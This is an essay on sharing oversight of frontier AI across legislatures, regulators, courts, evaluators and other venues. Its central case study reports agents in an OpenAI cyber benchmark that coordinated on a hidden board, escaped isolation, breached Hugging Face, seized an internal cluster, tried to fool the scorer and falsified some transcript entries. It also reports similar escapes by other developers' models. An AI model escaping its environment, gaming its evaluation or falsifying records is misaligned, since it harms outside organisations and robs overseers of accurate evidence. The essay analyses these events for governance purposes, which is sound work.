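# Which venues beyond AI developers should shape oversight of advanced AI development

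## What is being overseen, and what a venue of oversight is

Oversight of advanced AI development means examining the companies that build the most capable AI models and being able to act on any problems found. At present the companies make most of the decisions, including what to train, how to test it, which employees may use it and when to sell it. Advocates of shared oversight argue that legislatures, regulators, courts, standards bodies, auditors, civil society and local communities should each have a defined part in oversight. Advocates of a developer-centred approach argue that effort should go mainly into governance inside the companies, which have the knowledge and the access, with outside institutions in a supporting role. Much of the disagreement is about what each party can see, and when.

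### The models and the stages of their development

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, including both the models and the systems built on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can do many kinds of task, from summarising text to writing software, rather than one specialised job. A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. There are few developers, partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers increasingly run their models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line.

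Outsiders can exert some control over a frontier model at five stages, and the kind of control differs at each. The first is the data centre. The main training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and those chips need a building, a power supply and usually somebody's permission. This makes a data centre hard to hide, but nobody can tell from the building what the model inside it will be able to do.

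Developers train models out of public view. They first feed the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data, then refine it, for instance by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Internal testing and use follow, although in practice these stages overlap and repeat. Release is the easiest stage to write rules for, because it is public and has a date. Evidence of harm is most plentiful once the public is using the model, but the decision that mattered may have been made months earlier. Testing before release does not fully solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

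Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. It can carry more risk than a product launch. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an internal research system might be able to run code on the developer's own servers, which a public chatbot cannot do. Companies also often use internal versions that comply with any request. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of this stage was apparently absent. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment.

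Discussions of AI oversight often refer to safety frameworks and safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count, and most such commitments remain voluntary. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. A framework is a promise made in advance about procedures for many models, whereas a safety case covers one system and critics can challenge each of its premises. For example, if the argument relies on a test environment having no route to the internet, someone can check whether it has one.

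### Venues, and what makes one a venue of oversight

The word "venue" comes from political science. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used it for institutions such as government departments, congressional committees and courts, where "authoritative decisions are made". *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) summarizes their account of how an issue spreads between venues. A small circle of officials and interest groups gains control of an issue and keeps it by presenting the issue as technical, dull or already solved, so that others don't get involved. Groups that lose inside the circle then have a reason to seek a more sympathetic institution with power over the same issue, which political scientists call venue shopping. In an article on civilian nuclear policy, Baumgartner and Jones described these other institutions as "avenues of appeal for the disaffected". When one of them takes up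 the issue, it brings in new people who see the problem differently, which makes it easier for the next institution to join.

American nuclear power is their best-known case. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry and a few congressional committees controlled nuclear policy among themselves, and enthusiasm for nuclear power was general. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns at public licensing hearings, and more congressional committees became involved. Courts applied a new environmental statute to licences the Commission had already granted, and state and local governments used planning law to delay construction. The accident at Three Mile Island then reinforced the industry's new public image. Cairney noted in 2011 that nobody had commissioned a plant since 1977.

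A single office can set off the same kind of change. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, trace most of the action behind the US tobacco settlement to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied. Their theory explains how policy changes, but not whether the change is an improvement. The openness that let safety concerns into nuclear policy also let opponents use planning rules to stall plants. Cairney adds that climate change may alter the nuclear industry's image again.

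For AI, the term needs a slightly broader meaning. A venue of oversight is an institution that has authority or influence over how frontier AI is developed, and has its own rules on who may raise a matter and what it can decide. "Influence" includes auditors and campaign groups, which cannot order a developer to do anything. The rules matter just as much, because they limit which questions each venue can settle. A court generally hears a matter only when someone brings a legal grievance, and then decides the legal question before it. A planning board can refuse permission for a building, but it has no say over which dangerous abilities a model's tests should cover.

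Oversight is narrower than governance. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* defines that field broadly, to include the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people research, develop, deploy and use AI. Oversight is wider than regulation, which consists of binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces. An outside evaluator's report, for example, is oversight even where no law requires it. In technical monitoring, software or staff watch what a model does and produce records. Oversight begins when those records reach somebody who is entitled to ask questions about them and has the power, directly or through another body, to change what happens next.

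### Six functions

Whichever venues take part, somebody has to do six jobs:

- setting rules: stating in advance what developers must do and which risks are too great;
- obtaining evidence: finding out what a model can do and what the developer actually did;
- permitting or stopping: deciding whether a data centre, a training run, a test or a release goes ahead;
- enforcing: attaching a consequence to a broken rule;
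- compensating: making sure that people who suffer harm receive something for it;
- giving public consent: deciding, on behalf of the people who bear a risk and answerably to them, that the risk is acceptable.

The table gives the usual powers of each kind of institution. "Full" means the institution can do the job on its own authority where the law gives it the ordinary powers of its kind. "Part" means it can do the job only within a narrow field or with someone else's help.

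| Venue | Rules | Evidence | Permit or stop | Enforce | Compensate | Public consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Part | Full | Full | Part | Part | – |
| Legislature | Full | Part | Part | – | Part | Full |
| Regulator | Part | Full | Full | Full | – | Part |
| Court | Part | Part | Full | Full | Full | – |
| Standards body | Part | – | – | – | – | – |
| Auditor or independent evaluator | – | Part | – | – | – | – |
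| Insurer | Part | Part | – | Part | Full | – |
| Civil society and insiders | – | Part | – | Part | – | Part |
| Local government | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part |

The developer's row shows much of the appeal of the developer-centred view, since only the developer can look at everything and halt a run within minutes. The row is weak on jobs where the company would be judging itself or speaking for people who never chose it. A court's row looks strong, but a court can do none of those jobs until somebody sues. An independent evaluator, meaning a body outside the developer that tests models or checks whether the developer kept its commitments, has only one entry marked "Part", and how much it can do there depends on how much the developer agrees to show it.

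### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. The company ran the tests without some of the safeguards on its public products because it wanted to find the upper limit of the models' abilities. Tens of thousands of agents worked in environments that OpenAI intended to isolate from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

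By 8 July some of the agents had found a way to discuss them, leaving messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. The agents also regained the internet access that agents had first obtained in May. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then returned to OpenAI's internal network and by 19 July had taken full administrative control of a research cluster.

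Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, and it contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before anybody knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, with no sign of tampering in the public models. When the company's investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators switched to a model whose weights anyone can download and ran it on their own machines.

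OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". It later reported that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services. It said the events did not affect its own customers' data.

The fuller account that OpenAI published on 26 August was more critical of the company. An internal team had seen agents using a message board, and reaching the internet against the rules, as early as late May. On 5 July, after agent activity took down a shared service, the security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. The rebuild unintentionally wiped the message board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed, and the tests resumed. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging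 Face breach* (2026), reported this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimated that the version in use by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It paused some training, kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold, and extended monitoring to all training and testing of this type that involves its stronger models. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI chose all of these substantial changes itself, and it will decide when the paused work restarts.

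OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. An oversight rule that applied only at release would therefore have missed nearly all of this activity.

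METR also gave a different explanation for why it happened. In July, OpenAI had said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI had never turned that check on.

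About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases it found were small trials, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, the finding complicates any attempt to oversee AI by reading its records.

The terms of the investigation deserve as much attention as its results. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR stated that, except where noted, no removal mattered to its conclusions. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not query the main model involved. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and said they could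 not rule out that it had misled them. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again and that this had affected judgment calls in the drafting. METR had earlier set out what a full inquiry would cover, including the causes in training and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this could take weeks or months.

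The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. The public relies on OpenAI's account of these matters, informed by advisers the company engaged. California's attorney general also filed a lawsuit over the safeguards on 16 November, as Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

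## The argument for sharing oversight beyond the developers

Polycentric governance is governance by several formally independent decision-making centres whose areas of responsibility overlap. People who call AI oversight "polycentric" may be describing it or recommending that it work this way. The description is already accurate. Urs Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* lists national laws, city rules, company principles, technical standards and international declarations that all apply to AI, and notes that no single body has ultimate authority over them. Gasser wrote it while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and several US states have since added laws of their own.

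Proponents recommend that these institutions share oversight, each with a defined role. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes one way to divide the work. Developers would be responsible for training, safety testing and documentation, and the organisations that use AI would monitor it locally. Regulators and legal institutions would handle standards, liability and enforcement, while civil society and the public would provide criticism and democratic pressure.

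The fact that many sets of rules already apply to AI does not show that oversight should be shared. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) agree that many rules apply, but they call the result "an incoherent patchwork". They blame lawmakers for borrowing rules made for products, online platforms or infrastructure, which fit AI only partly. They would replace the patchwork with an arrangement designed so that people, the state, companies and AI systems check one another. The most contentious part of the proposal is counting AI systems as a fourth actor, which the argument for sharing oversight does not require. They claim only that some AI systems exercise power in society, not that those systems are persons.

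### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that overlapping institutions can work. She studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users made and enforced their own rules. The ones that lasted shared several features, including clear boundaries, a say for users in the rules, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies these principles to AI and argues that with many centres of decision-making, rules can fit the setting they apply to, and an interest group finds it harder to capture the system because several bodies hold a veto.

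Ostrom's earlier, less famous research on American police is closer to the present problem. She and her colleagues found that small departments served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones did, but that shared services such as crime laboratories ran more efficiently where only a few bodies provided them. The best number of providers therefore depended on the service. For frontier AI, that might mean a few institutions with the equipment to test a model and many more that can act on the results.

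Ostrom's evidence does not transfer easily to frontier AI. Farmers who share an irrigation channel can see who is taking too much water, meet the same neighbours every season, and lose water themselves if the system fails. People outside a frontier developer cannot see what it is training, and most of them will never deal with it directly. Her cases show that shared governance is possible and suggest some conditions for it, but they do not establish whether frontier AI meets those conditions.

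The argument for sharing the oversight of frontier AI has five premises:

- The people who bear the risk are mostly not the people who decide.
- Developers have a conflict of interest, and competition sharpens it.
- Each venue has powers that the others lack.
- Several partly independent checks catch more dangers than one does.
- How much risk is acceptable is a question for the public.

The gap between those who make the decisions and those who bear the risks is a reason for some outside check, and so is the developers' conflict of interest, but a single strong regulator would be enough to address both. The case for several venues depends mainly on their different powers and on the value of separate checks.

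### Who decides and who bears the risk

In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of federal antitrust enforcement, ask who is in charge of "those in charge". They object that a handful of people, who answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders, make decisions whose harms fall on everybody else. They point to the record of Big Tech, including some of the firms now positioned to dominate AI. They attribute lost privacy and amplified misinformation to business decisions that saved the companies money and left society to deal with the harm.

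The risks of frontier AI may fall on everyone alive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Many people think that figure is far too high, but even a much lower chance would be a large risk for a few companies to take on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

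An AI executive bears one person's share of a catastrophe but a far larger share of the profits, so a gamble can look good to the executive and bad to almost everyone else, even though the executive would also lose everything in a catastrophe. Bystanders usually get some of an industry's benefits, but they can't always decline the risks the way customers can decline a product. Hugging Face, for example, had no chance to decline the OpenAI test that ended with agents inside its systems. Most industries impose some risk on bystanders, but those that impose serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power, generally have outside regulators.

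None of this requires many venues. Wheeler and Baer's own remedy is an expert federal agency.

### The conflict of interest

Developers can have a conflict of interest without anybody behaving badly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its most capable models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right. Rosenbacke and colleagues take these statements at face value and conclude that the problem is institutional. Each company can slow its own work but not the others', so a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. As a result, they all move faster than they think wise.

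Money adds to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues report an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multiyear commitments. Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *What Should Be Done* explains that a developer recovers a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. The article uses this to argue against open-ended government delays. That early revenue is also a good measure of how much a developer gives up when it voluntarily delays a release.

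Developers have reasons to be careful, including their reputation, their legal liability and staff who may resign, but these work best against harms that are quickly traced back to the company. They work less well where the harm is slow, where nobody can tell whose model caused it, or where the damage exceeds anything the company could pay. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want somebody outside the company to examine frontier models before the public gets them. In asking for outside scrutiny, they largely concede that developers' own incentives are not enough.

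President Trump's "morally binding" AI accord of autumn 2026 relies on voluntary promises, but whether such promises are enough is disputed. Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* objects that the accord leaves companies free to define their own oversight. According to the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) likewise stresses the need to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest.

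A harder objection is that outsiders have conflicts of interest too. Governments compete with other governments, auditors want to keep their clients, and regulators may hope for jobs in the industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a new oversight unit and lists capture by established companies as one of the dangers. It suggests protections such as a waiting period before staff can move between the unit and the industry.

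Sharing oversight helps here only if the outsiders' conflicts of interest differ from the developers' own. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a test of independence from NASA, which has a separate team check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. That team has its own managers and budget, because being separate in one respect is not enough. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was formally independent of the energy company Enron, but it signed off on Enron's accounts while Enron paid it millions. US regulators let Boeing check its own 737 MAX aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose these two cases to make a point, and the cases show that an outside body can formally exist yet add very little, but not how often such arrangements fail.

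### Powers that one institution lacks and another has

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. In frontier AI, different parties hold these powers, and no structure connects them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions. Independent evaluators can examine the systems and warn of problems, but they cannot stop anything. Governments can make binding rules, but only within their borders. On this view, real control requires someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to make a difference.

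In the Hugging Face incident, these abilities were split among several parties. The victim detected the intrusion, but only the developer could stop the agents at their source. METR and Redwood Research later read the agents' transcripts but had no authority to order a remedy. California's attorney general can ask a court for one, though months after the event. None of these parties could easily have done another's job.

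In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained how a regulator's different powers can support one another. They proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion and move through warnings and penalties towards withdrawing a licence. Regulators can then rely mostly on the milder measures, provided companies believe that they would use the severe ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

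Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that when a regulator and a company deal with each other for years, the familiarity that helps them cooperate makes it easier for the company to capture the regulator. They proposed giving a public-interest group a formal place in the process. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. It would need to notice when the regulator let something pass and be able to act on it, but it would not need to know more than the regulator.

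A public-interest group can also be captured, or can speak for only a small faction. Ayres and Braithwaite's partial solution was to let rival groups compete for the place. But some frontier test results are more dangerous than the information they had to deal with, which makes it harder to defend giving a campaign group full access. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) support a more modest version in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. They want rules that include representatives of civil society and give a stronger voice to creators, users and other people whom AI affects.

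The main objection to the premise about different powers is that power is of little use without knowledge. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) fairly states the case for the developer as gatekeeper, which is that the developer is first to see new capabilities and know of the danger. Outside expertise is also limited. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article on designing a US regulator, no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

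Outside institutions can get some of the knowledge they lack. A court can order a company to produce documents and can hear expert witnesses, and a regulator can require reports and hire evaluators to read them. But an order to hand over a million pages of agent transcripts achieves little if nobody outside the company can interpret them. Venues have different powers, which is a good reason to involve several of them, provided at least one has technical competence and the others can draw on it.

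### How much several checks add

The claim that several checks catch more problems than one check does rests partly on arithmetic. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose three bodies review frontier projects, each misses 20% of serious dangers, and any one of them can stop a project. If their checks are independent, meaning one body's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all three miss a danger is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% for a single body.

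Now suppose that in 10% of cases all three bodies rely on the same faulty evidence, such as a log that an AI agent has falsified, and all of them miss the danger as a result. Each body still misses 20% overall. That means each misses about 11% of the remaining cases (0.1 ÷ 0.9). The chance that all three miss a danger is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10.1%. This is more than twelve times the figure for independent checks, although no individual body has become any less accurate.

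On these numbers, separate evidence matters more than the number of venues. A fourth body relying on the same evidence would reduce the misses only from 10.12% to 10.01%, and no number of such bodies could bring the figure below 10%, because they would all miss the 10% of cases in which their shared evidence is faulty. If that evidence were faulty in 5% of cases instead, the original three would miss about 5.4%. Two bodies with entirely separate evidence would miss only 4%.

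Checks also stop some safe projects. If each body wrongly objects to 5% of safe projects, and these errors are independent, as assumed in the table, then three bodies with a veto each would stop 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of safe projects. The outcome depends heavily on how many bodies must object to stop a project.

| Rule | Dangerous projects that get through | Safe projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
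| One body checks alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three can stop a project | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must object | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must object | 48.8% | 0.01% |

If 10 of 1,000 projects were dangerous, one body working alone would let 2 of them through and stop about 50 safe projects. Three bodies with a veto each would catch almost all the dangerous projects and stop about 141 safe ones. The two extra bodies would stop about 48 more safe projects for each additional dangerous one they caught. With the shared faulty evidence described above, that number would rise to about 93.

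In practice, overseers of frontier AI rely on much of the same evidence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says outsiders rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. It discusses a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over whether one product was too dangerous to sell, and says there was no neutral way to settle it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the public learned of the Hugging Face incident only because the two companies volunteered the information.

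Separate venues could easily end up relying on the same evidence. If a regulator, a court and an insurer all used METR's report on that incident, they and METR would all depend on OpenAI's transcripts, many of them read by one of OpenAI's own models.

Using an outside party does not guarantee independence either. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by a third party and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The episode partly supports having several centres of oversight, because one company's disclosure prompted another to look. But the outside evaluator's environment had failed in much the same way as OpenAI's.

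Separate evidence has to come from sources the developer does not control. Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion is the best example, because it did not depend on OpenAI's account of events. Employees' reports, a data centre's power records and an evaluator's own unpublished tests could serve a similar purpose. Mandatory incident reports also help, although those the developer writes are still the developer's evidence. The Institute for Law & AI argues that such reports narrow the gap between what companies and governments know. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, argued on a Lawfare podcast for independent evaluation because developers, governments and the public need more equal information.

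### Why acceptable risk is a public question

Experts may one day have real numbers for a calculation like the one above, but people would still have to judge whether stopping one dangerous project justifies stopping 48 safe ones. That judgment depends on how they weigh a delayed medicine against a possible disaster, and on who would get the medicine and who would suffer the disaster. Technical knowledge gives a developer no special authority over that choice. Wheeler and Baer present a stark choice between rules written by the people who hold the power and rules written by democratic institutions answerable to the public.

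A legislature can set a tolerable level of risk for frontier AI without knowing how to measure that risk, much as it does when it sets policy on drinking water or aircraft. The public knows little about frontier AI, its opinion may swing after every incident, and a legislature may regulate the last failure instead of the next one. These are good reasons to leave the tests and estimates to specialists, but weaker reasons to let the specialists' employer decide how much danger other people should accept.

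It is much harder to say which public should decide. A model that a company trains in California could harm people in Kenya, who don't vote for California's legislature or the US Congress. The physicist Steven Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, argues that no country acting alone can limit which AI capabilities exist. He also argues that the difficulty of verification and the self-interest of those involved constrain any system of governance. Domestic venues can consent on behalf of their own citizens, which is better than nobody consenting, but the premise also requires the consent of people abroad, which these venues cannot give.

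Governments also disagree about their role. In November 2026, scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed the lessons of the Hugging Face attack for how government should respond (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026).

Legitimacy also matters for practical reasons. In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black examines regulators that have no legal mandate, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. They cannot use the law to compel compliance, so they depend on companies, campaigners and governments accepting their right to set rules. People may accept a regulator because doing so suits their interests, because they think it is morally right, or because they cannot imagine an alternative. Acceptance based on interest is the least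 durable. An evaluator that developers welcome only while its reports are favourable would have this kind of acceptance.

### Problems with spreading oversight

Black's article also explains how sharing oversight can weaken accountability. In a polycentric regime, one body may write the standards, another monitor compliance and a third enforce the rules. This creates what political theorists call the problem of many hands, where it is hard to hold the body that wrote the standards responsible for poor enforcement, or the enforcer responsible for rules it did not write.

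Suppose a standards body designs a safety test, an evaluator runs it, a regulator accepts the result, and the model then causes serious harm. Black describes three ways of assigning responsibility. One regulator could be responsible for everyone's work, which is clear but concentrates oversight in one body again. Each body could be responsible for the whole regime, which would give it a strong reason to check the others' work, but few evaluators would accept responsibility for rules they had no part in writing. Or each could be responsible only for its own part, which seems fairest, but all three might then show that they did their jobs properly even though the harm occurred.

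Black deliberately offers no general solution. For frontier AI, a combination looks more workable than any of the three alone. Each venue would be accountable for its own task, and one named public body for the gaps between tasks. That body would need to know who was supposed to do what and have a duty to report any task that nobody was doing, but it would not need power over all the others.

When several bodies share oversight, each may also check less carefully because it expects the others to catch its mistakes. In the earlier example, if this raised each body's miss rate from 20% to 40%, three independent checks would together still miss only 6.4%. At 60%, they would miss 21.6%, slightly more than one careful body working alone. Publishing what each body examined would make such carelessness easier to see.

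Cooperation between venues also requires concessions. Black gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. To get the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce its standards, it had to give up its blacklists of noncompliant countries. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation, or a regulator that needs another government's, may have to make similar concessions.

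Anyone can venue shop by taking a dispute to the institution most likely to favour them. This helped the safety critics of American nuclear power, but AI developers can do it too, usually with more money and lawyers. A company might choose the most lenient evaluator, build in the most welcoming county, or ask a national legislature to override a state's strict rules.

The danger is greatest where one favourable decision is enough. If a developer could approach three evaluators in turn and rely on whichever one cleared its model, a dangerous model would be stopped only if all three objected. More venues would then weaken oversight, because 48.8% of dangers would get through, more than twice as many as with one evaluator (see the last row of the table). Assigning evaluators to developers, or requiring developers to publish every evaluation they commission, would remove much of the advantage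 of seeking out a favourable evaluator. Giving each venue a distinct question also helps, because a planning board's approval of a building then cannot count as approval of the model inside it.

Giving every venue a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten independent bodies each wrongly objected to 5% of safe projects, about 40% of safe projects would stop. Delay can also do harm. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, warns against scrutiny that holds back models needed for defence, and notes that safety restrictions on commercial models had hampered Hugging Face's investigators.

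One way to limit vetoes is to let an outside body examine models without the power to block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a US proposal of this kind. A federal testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not stop it, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute noted that such a requirement is only as strong as the centre's staffing and tools. This design would keep a slow centre from holding up a safe model, but it would also let a dangerous one through if the centre were understaffed.

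Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an outside supervisor the power to stop a developer, but only from taking steps on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Other venues could bring their evidence to the supervisor without each gaining a veto, and developers would know in advance which decisions might have to wait.

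## Legislatures and regulators

An outside supervisor needs legal authority to stop a developer. Legislatures grant that authority by passing laws, and in doing so they decide on the public's behalf how much risk is acceptable. Regulators then apply the laws to particular companies. No other venue combines their powers to demand information before anything goes wrong, impose the same duties on every developer at once, and penalise a company that ignores those duties even if no victim sues.

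Duties that apply to every developer help most with the problem of competition, because a rule that slows all of them does not change who is ahead. But no government has authority over every competitor. The European Union gets around this partly by applying its rules to any company that sells a model there, wherever the company is based.

By early December 2026, the EU had the strongest formal powers but had not used the most severe of them. Three American states had passed laws that mainly require disclosure, while Congress had several drafts but had not passed a statute.

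### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the Commission's AI Office would begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

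The European Commission says on its help pages that technical compliance dialogues are its "first tool of choice". If dialogue is not enough, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. The Commission must state in its request what it wants, why, by when, and what fines apply to a false or misleading answer.

The Commission can also examine the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. Examiners may request access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. They can require the developer to switch off logs of their activity, so that the company can't learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them. The Commission may appoint outside experts,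 but it must take into account any contracts those experts had with developers over at least the previous twelve months.

METR had to accept OpenAI's limits when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Under the EU regulation the public authority sets the terms, and a developer that refuses access can be fined.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict sale of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act.

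The largest fine under Article 101 is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

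These powers are considerable on paper, but the office can stop a model mainly by restricting its sale in Europe. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not have halted agents that were already running in OpenAI's own test environment. The office's capacity is also modest. Fewer than a third of its staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but most of them have other jobs, mainly at universities.

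### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Several developers had by then disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, Google also disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

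Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the AI Office's formal requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the formal requests. An evaluator that depends on a developer's voluntary cooperation would have had to accept the documents or publish a complaint.

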